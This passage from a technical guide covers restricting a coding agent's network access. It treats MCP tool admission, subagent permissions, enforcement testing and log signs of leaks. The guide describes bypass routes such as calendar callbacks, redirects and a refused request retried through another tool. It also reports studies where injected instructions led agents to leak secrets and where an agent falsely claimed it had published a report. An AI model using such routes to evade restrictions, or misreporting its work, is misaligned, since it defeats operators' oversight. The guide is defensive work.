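4. The client fetches the list again.

A client can miss a change in several ways. The specification says only that a server "should" send the notice, so a server can skip it without breaking the standard. A client that never opened a stream gets no notice at all. If the connection drops, the client has to open a new stream, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, a guide for TypeScript developers, warns that its development kit doesn't do this automatically. The kit can automatically open the first stream and fetch the list after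 each change, but these updates silently stop if the developer later registers another handler for the same notices.

Notices help start a review promptly, but the restriction shouldn't depend on them. The harness or gateway can store the exact definition of every admitted tool, including its description and arguments, and refuse calls to any tool whose current definition differs. If a notice is missed, a new tool then stays unavailable, as long as the harness fetches a fresh list before it relies on the stored one. The stored record also needs to identify the server by its configured address or program, because the specification warns that two servers may offer tools with the same name and doesn't guarantee that the servers' own names differ.

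This comparison detects only changes that appear in the definition. The company running a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description. With a local server, the operator can pin the version and treat each new version as a new set of tools. The operator of an agent that uses a remote server has to rely on limits at the service, repeated testing or trust in the company.

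### What a server's own labels are worth

MCP lets a server attach annotations to its tools. Four of them are hints about how a tool behaves, and if one is missing, the client should assume the more dangerous value.

| Hint | Question | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
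| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes |

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the reason: "An untrusted server can lie." A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, because nothing in the protocol checks the label against the code.

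The designers disagreed about whether this made the annotations useless. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The specification ended up calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The blog post defends them as one input to decisions such as when to ask for confirmation, but it relies on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

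Even a server that sets these four hints accurately can't use them to express the two-host restriction. The openWorldHint can indicate that a tool contacts outside systems, but not which hosts it contacts, who chooses them or when the request goes out. Each hint also describes only one tool, while the danger may come from a combination of tools.

An operator can still use the hints in one direction. Let V(t) be the effects of tool t that a review hasn't ruled out, and H(t) the effects that its server's hints admit to. The tool's effect declaration, the record of what it can do and reach, is then

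D(t) = V(t) ∪ H(t)

A server's hint can add an effect to a tool's declaration but never remove one. The operator can accept a destructive label without checking it, because a false warning causes only some inconvenience, but someone still has to check that a tool labeled read-only really is.

### An admission procedure

A new tool should go through the same six steps whether it comes from a vendor, a colleague or a stranger.

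1. **Keep it unavailable.** The harness neither offers the tool to the model nor accepts calls to it until it has an effect declaration.
2. **Write the declaration.** It covers what the tool reads, changes and contacts, whose login it uses, and whether anything happens after the call returns.
3. **Check the declaration.** Someone other than the tool's supplier reads the code or, if that isn't available, runs harmless trials. Any effect that remains uncertain stays in the declaration.
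4. **Recompute what the agent can reach.** The operator adds the tool to the inventory, repeats the reachability calculation and compares the result with the previous one.
5. **Block forbidden effects.** If the new tool makes one reachable, the tool stays out until a rule or boundary closes the route.
6. **Record exceptions.** If the organisation needs the tool anyway, a named person approves the exception and gives it an expiry date.

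Let S be the effects the agent could produce before, S′ those it could produce with the new tool, and F the forbidden ones. The tool passes step 5 if

(S′ \ S) ∩ F = ∅

This comparison misses new routes to a forbidden effect that already has an exception. If the effect is in S because someone approved one route to it, a second route adds nothing new to S′. The operator may later close the first route and wrongly believe that the effect is no longer possible. For any effect with an exception, the comparison should therefore cover routes as well as effects.

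The same calculation can show whether the new rules break permitted work. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that refuses any tool missing from its catalogue. Before deployment, the system's analyser looks for combinations of permissions that could leak data, and for legitimate tasks that need permissions the agent can't hold at the same time. In a simulated bank's policy, it found a permission that conflicting rules had made impossible to obtain.

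### Adding a calendar tool

Suppose the developers want the agent to schedule code reviews. They find an MCP server for a calendar service with a tool called create_event, which its supplier describes as "Creates an event in the user's calendar." The server sets openWorldHint to false. Among the tool's arguments is an optional callback address, and when the event starts, the calendar company's computer sends an HTTP request to that address. The reviewer writes this declaration:

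```
tool:       create_event
changes:    the user's calendar
contacts:   the calendar service, during the call
            any host in the callback address, when the event starts
login:      the user's calendar account
afterwards: the request can go out after the session has ended
```

The hint is wrong, so the reviewer ignores it. For the trial, the reviewer schedules an event a few minutes ahead with a callback to the operator's test host, then watches that host's log until after the event starts. Checking the log as soon as the call returns would miss the request.

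Assume that the operator has already closed the other routes to an unapproved host. Repeating the calculation produces two new conditions.

| Round | New condition | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The calendar holds an event with an address chosen by the agent | create_event |
| 2 | An HTTP request goes to an unapproved host | The calendar company's computer, when the event starts |

The second condition is forbidden, so the tool fails. The agent's sandbox, proxy and firewall can't stop the request, because it comes from another company's computer, possibly days later. The address can also carry data, such as a password the agent has read from a file.

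If the server also has a tool for reading events, the calendar becomes a new source of prompt injection, since strangers can send invitations. The MCP blog post mentions a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. An injected instruction could make the agent send data out through create_event, without a tool that runs code.

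The operator has several ways to make the tool acceptable.

- If the calendar service lets an administrator turn callbacks off for the agent's account, that closes the route for every tool on the server, and for the browser if it uses the same account.
- The operator can put a small adapter in front of the server that offers create_event without the callback argument. The adapter must also cover the tools for editing and importing events if they accept an address.
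- A custom check can compare the address with the two approved hosts. This leaves a gap if the calendar company's computer follows redirects.

Claude Code's own argument rules would be a poor fit here because they can't match nested arguments and they compare only the literal text the model sends. A gateway also has to read the whole request to tell whether a create_event call includes a callback. The July revision of MCP copies each tool's name into a header so that gateways can decide quickly, but the name is the same with or without a callback.

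Now suppose that the team needs callbacks for a month to start scheduled builds on a third host. The exception might look like this:

```
exception:   HTTP request to builds.example.com,
             by the calendar service only
reason:      scheduled builds until the new build system is ready
approved by: the head of the development team
expires:     7 November 2026
on expiry:   refuse new callbacks and remove those still pending
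```

The last line matters because an event created on 6 November can send its request in December. Refusing new calls after the expiry date wouldn't stop that request, and a recurring event could keep sending requests indefinitely. Any permission for actions that take effect later needs a way to cancel what the agent has already scheduled.

### Routes closed one update at a time

A restriction can also change when the operator adds nothing. Anthropic's documentation records the version in which Claude Code began applying certain existing checks to particular routes.

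| Version | Route that the check now covers |
|---|---|
| 2.1.228 | The Write tool, on a path that a Read rule denies |
| 2.1.257 | Files that a shell command takes as redirected input |
| 2.1.268 | The real location of a folder that a rule names through a link |
| 2.1.269 | Files written by tee, a command that copies its input to a file |
| 2.1.290 | Images whose paths the user pastes, and names in folder listings |

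Before each of these versions, an operator could have written a rule that looked correct but left the listed route open. Anthropic's developers know their tools better than any customer does, and it still took them several releases to bring these routes under the rules. There is no evidence in the record that anyone exploited the gaps, but their history is a good reason to expect more. Some gaps are still documented. For example, a Read deny rule doesn't stop the tool that edits notebooks, so the operator has to add an Edit rule.

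Before these updates, a sandbox with the file rules merged into its configuration would have covered the two shell routes in the table, redirected input and tee. It wouldn't have covered the Write tool or pasted images, which the harness handles outside the sandbox.

Updates can also open routes. Until version 2.1.268, denying the whole WebFetch tool also stopped the agent from reading artifacts. That release narrowed this rule while extending another kind. Delaying updates leaves old gaps open, but installing them automatically may remove a protection without the operator noticing. It is usually better to delay an update just long enough to repeat the trials on the new version.

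### Subagents and resumed sessions

A subagent should never be able to do more than its parent. Let L(parent) be what the parent may do now, and G what the operator grants to that kind of subagent. The subagent may then do

L(child) = L(parent) ∩ G

If the parent may contact only docs.example.com and the subagent's own settings list both approved hosts, the subagent can still contact only docs.example.com. In Claude Code, the operator can also deny a particular subagent by name, which is useful when that subagent has tools the others lack.

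Suresh and Gao implement this limit with signed tokens. Each token permits one action on one resource, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. A parent can pass a token on only if

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  t′ ≤ t,  d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, t the expiry time and d the number of times agents may still pass the permission on. The marked symbols belong to the child. Since d falls at every step, the chain can't grow forever.

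Each time a subagent makes a call, a gateway checks every link from the subagent's token back to the original, even if it found the chain valid earlier. If someone has revoked any token in the chain, the call fails. The gateway compares each child's limits with those its parent had when it passed the permission on. If a policy is tightened later, existing tokens therefore keep their old limits until someone revokes them or they expire. In the bank example, tokens expire after 30 seconds.

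Suresh and Gao's system blocked every unauthorised attempt and allowed all legitimate operations in their controlled tests, which included several agents working together. They designed the scenarios themselves, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than that it would cope with an unfamiliar team of agents.

Limits on combining permissions have to cover the parent agent and all its subagents together. If one subagent can read passwords and another can contact a public site, each may satisfy a rule against holding both permissions, but they could still leak a password by passing it through their parent.

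A resumed session raises a similar problem, because the policy may have changed while the session was closed. Docker's program resumes a session in its stored mode unless the user explicitly chooses another. Suppose a session starts in autonomous mode on Friday, and an operator changes the default from autonomous to restricted on Monday. When the session resumes after the change, it is still in autonomous mode, and its subagents inherit that mode. Although the subagents have no more authority than their parent, the parent has more than the current default would give it.

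The harness should recompute a session's limits from the current policy when the session resumes and during long sessions, while keeping any stricter limits the user chose. In Claude Code, a rule change made in the permissions dialog takes effect at the agent's next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, users could not open the dialog while the agent was working and had to wait for it to finish its turn.

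When a user permanently approves a third host, the approval is saved and applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Removing the host from the policy record doesn't delete the saved rule, so the operator also has to find and remove that rule or make the managed settings the only source of rules.

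## Testing whether the restriction holds

The operator can rerun the harmless trials used to find the open routes and check whether the rules have closed them. They also need to know whether the rules still allow permitted work, and what happens when a real model works on real tasks.

### Building the test table

The test table has a row for each effect and a column for each known route to it. In the running example, the columns are the six tools that can lead to an HTTP request. Each cell is one harmless trial. For example, the tester has the browser open a page on the test host, then checks that host's log for the request. To test a restriction on files, the tester compares a dummy file's contents before and after the trial. Chen and colleagues' audit of 599 outcomes is a much larger table of the same kind.

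The agent's own report is poor evidence of whether the restriction held. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to publish a short status report. The agent's sandbox had no network access, so a program outside it forwarded approved requests. In four runs, that program refused the request and the agent claimed it had published the report anyway, but the receiving server had no record of a report from any of those runs.

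Some rows should contain permitted actions, so that the table also shows wrongful blocking. Two of the four refused reports were harmless but failed because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the rule required a line break. A scripted request in the form the rule required had passed beforehand. When Singh and Srinivasa changed the rule to accept both notations, both harmless reports got through in a new set of runs, and the rule still stopped both reports that carried a secret. The tester should therefore replay permitted requests that a model has sent, as well as requests written to fit the rule.

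### Testing the enforcers without a model

In a direct test, a script issues the tool calls instead of the model. The tester first contacts the test host from outside the agent's environment to confirm that the host is running. After that, if a request doesn't appear in the host's log, something blocked it. If one forbidden request arrives, the restriction has failed, no matter how many other tests pass.

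Suppose the operator runs the issue tracker's server and has set up the container, firewall, proxy and rules described earlier. The test produces these results:

| Trial | Expected | web_fetch | shell | browser | issue_tracker | spawn_agent | write_file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the test host | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Request to the tracker's own host | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
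| Approved host redirects to the test host | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | **Arrived** | Blocked | Blocked |
| Page from docs.example.com | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived |
| File from packages.example.com | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived |

Each row has one expected result for all six tools because the policy depends on the host. In the issue_tracker column, the tracker's server tries to fetch an attachment. A spawn_agent cell counts as blocked only if the subagent fails with every tool it has. For write_file, the script adds a request to the project's tests, and the test runner runs them. The redirect trial needs an approved host that the tester controls, so the tester adds one to the policy in a copy of the setup. Trials with the two real approved hosts pass if the content received matches a known copy,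 because the tester can't read those hosts' logs.

The second row tests the proxy separately. The firewall would block the shell's request to the test host even if the proxy had failed, but the firewall allows requests to the tracker, so only the proxy can stop the shell from contacting it.

To find out why the cell failed, the tester checks the log of the component that enforces the restriction on that route, in this case the tracker's server.

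| What the enforcer's log contains | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for the request | The enforcer wasn't running, or the request didn't pass through it | Start it, and make the route fail whenever it is down |
| An entry to which no rule applied | A missing rule | Derive the rule from the policy record and install it |
| An entry permitted under the wrong host | A wrong mapping from the call to its effects | Correct the mapping |

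The log has one entry, which permits a fetch from the approved host, and none for the redirect. The server blocked the direct request to the test host, so the rule exists and the enforcer is running. The mapping is wrong because it includes only the host in the attachment's URL, and a redirect can send the server to another. The operator can have the server check every redirect or refuse them all. The tester then runs the whole table again, as after any change to the tools or rules, because refusing redirects might break a legitimate download.

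The tester should also stop each enforcer in turn. With the proxy stopped, the shell should not be able to reach any host, including the approved ones. If the shell can still fetch a page from docs.example.com, it has a route that bypasses the proxy.

### What a set of chosen actions can show

Singh and Srinivasa directly tested one of their own controls, a policy that checks a tool call before it runs. They wrote 22 actions, labelled each one in advance, and gave them to the policy without using an agent or container.

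| Label | Actions | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Prohibited | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Known blind spot | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both blind spots involved requests to an approved service. One carried a line from a made-up secrets file, and the other included a path value that the policy ignores. The policy checks where a request goes but not what it contains, so it allowed both.

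Without the last row, the policy would have scored 20 out of 20. Singh and Srinivasa say the test establishes how the policy treats these particular actions. It can't show how often the policy would wrongly block ordinary work, because the 14 legitimate actions aren't a random sample of that work. It also can't prove that earlier experiments used the same version of the policy. An operator's own table has the same limits, but it's still useful to include known gaps so that nobody mistakes a perfect score for complete coverage.

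### Giving a model ordinary tasks

The direct test covers only routes that someone has listed. A second test gives an agent ordinary work that provides a reason to take the restricted action. For the coding agent, a bug report might point to a log file on the test host, or a library's instructions might link to an example there. The tester records whether a request reached the test host, whether the agent finished the task, whether it stopped to ask, and whether it tried another tool after a refusal. If a request arrives by an unlisted route, the tester adds a column for that route to the table.

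The tester should also run the tasks with the restriction turned off. If the model never contacts the test host in those runs, the tester can't tell from a clean result with the restriction on whether the enforcers work. One of Singh and Srinivasa's tasks was meant to lead the model to change a protected file, but the model never changed it, even without controls. They therefore don't count the absence of changes under the stricter settings as prevention.

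The main experiments tested one small open model on two sets of tasks, running each task twice with each combination of controls. In the attack runs, the agent read material that contained planted instructions. A run counted as harmful if a secret reached a server, the agent contacted a forbidden server, or a protected file changed.

| Controls | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless runs completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
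|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Call check | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Call check and sandbox, with approved requests forwarded | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from the secrets file | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

On the first set, the combination in the last row looks perfect. In one task in the larger set, however, the search missed a leak because the agent sent only the secret value, not the whole line the search was set to match. The sandbox had no harmful runs in either set, but it blocked every legitimate upload, so a tester who counted only breaches would think it was the best choice.

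Some tasks can't be completed under a given policy, and the tester should count them separately. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on 89 tasks under policies of different strictness, distinguishes tasks that a policy makes impossible from those with a demonstrated solution. Interventions in response to a task's content ended 73 trials early, and 70 of these counted as failures. Nineteen of the 70 were on tasks that the policy made impossible, so only the other 51 could have succeeded without the intervention.

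Runs without a usable result shouldn't count as safe. In a further test, Singh and Srinivasa left 12 of 80 runs unscored because a reviewing model hadn't returned a readable verdict. With one combination of controls, 4 of the 8 scored runs were harmful and 4 more runs were unscored, so the true number could be from 4 to 8 out of 12. The check for harm can also be wrong. In another experiment, a search for a secret in certain encoded forms found five leaks, and decoding the requests later revealed three more. The two-host restriction is easier to score because any request to the test host is a breach.

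### How many clean runs are enough

If the true breach rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a breach | Upper 95% bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Singh and Srinivasa give the first three bounds for their own results. The sandbox's 0 breaches in 14 runs are compatible with a breach rate of almost one in five. Even 300 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean about ten breaches for an agent that does 1,000 such tasks a month.

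The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester runs 30 tasks twice each and the second run always ends like the first, the 60 runs provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, and the bound is about 10% instead of 5%. The bound also applies only to the tasks and model tested. A newer model may try routes that the old one did not, and an attacker will choose the inputs most likely to cause a breach.

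A low bound also doesn't show that every route is closed. If the shell can reach the test host but the model tries it in only one run out of 500, 300 test runs would probably all be clean. The direct test would find this route in one trial, so it makes sense to run that test first and then use the model to look for unlisted routes and permitted actions that get blocked.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

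Even if the restriction holds in the model test, the agent may keep trying blocked calls or give up on work it could have finished. The wording of the refusal is one possible cause.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. One kind contained only a notice that the call had not run, while the other contained the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Each of five models did 278 tasks with each kind of refusal.

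| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later met the requirement and ran | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The hint clearly helped agents recover from refusals, but the small difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Four of the five models completed more tasks with the hint. The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but the refusals can't explain most of that drop. It solved 43 tasks only with bare refusals, and in 35 of those it had received no refusal in the hint condition.

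*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 70 cases where an agent had read planted instructions. The agent completed the user's task in 42 cases when the system gave the reason for a refusal, 37 when it reported only that it had denied the call, and 35 when it gave no message. Of the cases with a refusal, 56%, 70% and 77% respectively had more than one.

Agents may also need to be told when to stop. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to some questions from a search index and varied what the search tool returned. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it didn't know in 15.6% of cases when the tool returned irrelevant results as usual. The rate was 25.3% with a bare code for "no result", 34.2% with an explanation, and 69.6% when the message also included a suggestion to try a different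 query or answer "unknown".

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, an explanation from the tool raised the average rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the system prompt raised it to 17.3%. An operator should therefore put the instruction to stop in both places and test it with the model in use. These experiments concerned missing information, so they don't show that a model will stop looking for a way around a ban.

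A refusal for the two-host restriction could read:

```
Blocked:    HTTP request to blog.example.net
Rule:       no tool or program may contact any host except
            docs.example.com and packages.example.com
Permitted:  read the documentation with web_fetch,
            install libraries with the package installer
Otherwise:  do not try another tool. If the task needs this
            host, stop and ask the user.
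```

The first two entries describe the forbidden effect, so the agent has no reason to think that only web_fetch is off limits. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for approving a coding agent's commands that words its refusals similarly. Each refusal names the violated boundary or harmful effect without repeating any secret, and tells the agent to choose a safer alternative instead of retrying the same operation in another form.

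Whether the agent should ask or carry on depends on whether anyone is available to answer. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the operator choose among several modes. In one, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, it suggests a way to do the task without the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. If the coding agent runs overnight with nobody to ask, it should finish what it can and report the blocked request at the end.

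Refusals by a sandbox or proxy take extra work to make clear to the agent because they reach it as an error inside some program's output. A failed test may show only that a connection didn't open, which the agent could mistake for a temporary fault. In Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer, the harness collects the accesses refused during a tool call and adds them to the result the model reads. An operator's harness could do the same with the proxy's refusals.

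### What to log and which signs show a leak

In daily use, the operator can't see the logs of a stranger's server, so the harness, the proxy, the firewall and the tracker's server need to record what they refuse and what they allow.

For each tool call, the harness should log the session, the agent or subagent, the tool and its arguments, the effect and resource the call maps to, the decision, and the policy version. Sankar and colleagues' system records each approved call before the tool runs, so a call that sends a request and then crashes still has an entry. Afterwards, the system adds whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. The proxy and firewall should log the host, the time and, where possible, the process that made the connection. The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these logs.

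The operator can compare entries from different tools only if they describe the effect in the same terms. Suppose the logs for one session contain:

```
14:02:11  harness  web_fetch: HTTP request to blog.example.net   refused
14:02:40  harness  shell: run the project's tests                permitted
14:02:43  proxy    HTTP request to blog.example.net              forwarded
```

The agent's request was refused through one tool and then succeeded through another, so the restriction doesn't cover every route. The shell entry looks harmless on its own, and the operator can see the connection only by searching for the refused host in later entries, including those of subagents. If the last entry had recorded a refusal, the restriction would have held. The operator would still have reason to find out why the tests contacted that host, since the refusal message may not have discouraged a second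 attempt.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A refusal, then the same effect through another tool | An open route |
| A connection to an unapproved host that no tool call explains | A program running something the agent wrote earlier |
| Network traffic from a tool with no recorded decision | A tool that no enforcer covers, or an enforcer that has stopped |
| A sudden end to refusals that used to be common | A new exception, or an enforcer that has stopped |

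The last sign can also have a harmless cause, such as a change in the agent's work. A scheduled request to the test host through each route helps to distinguish a harmless cause from a fault in enforcement, because each request should produce a refusal. If a refusal is missing, the operator can check the enforcer before the agent next needs it.
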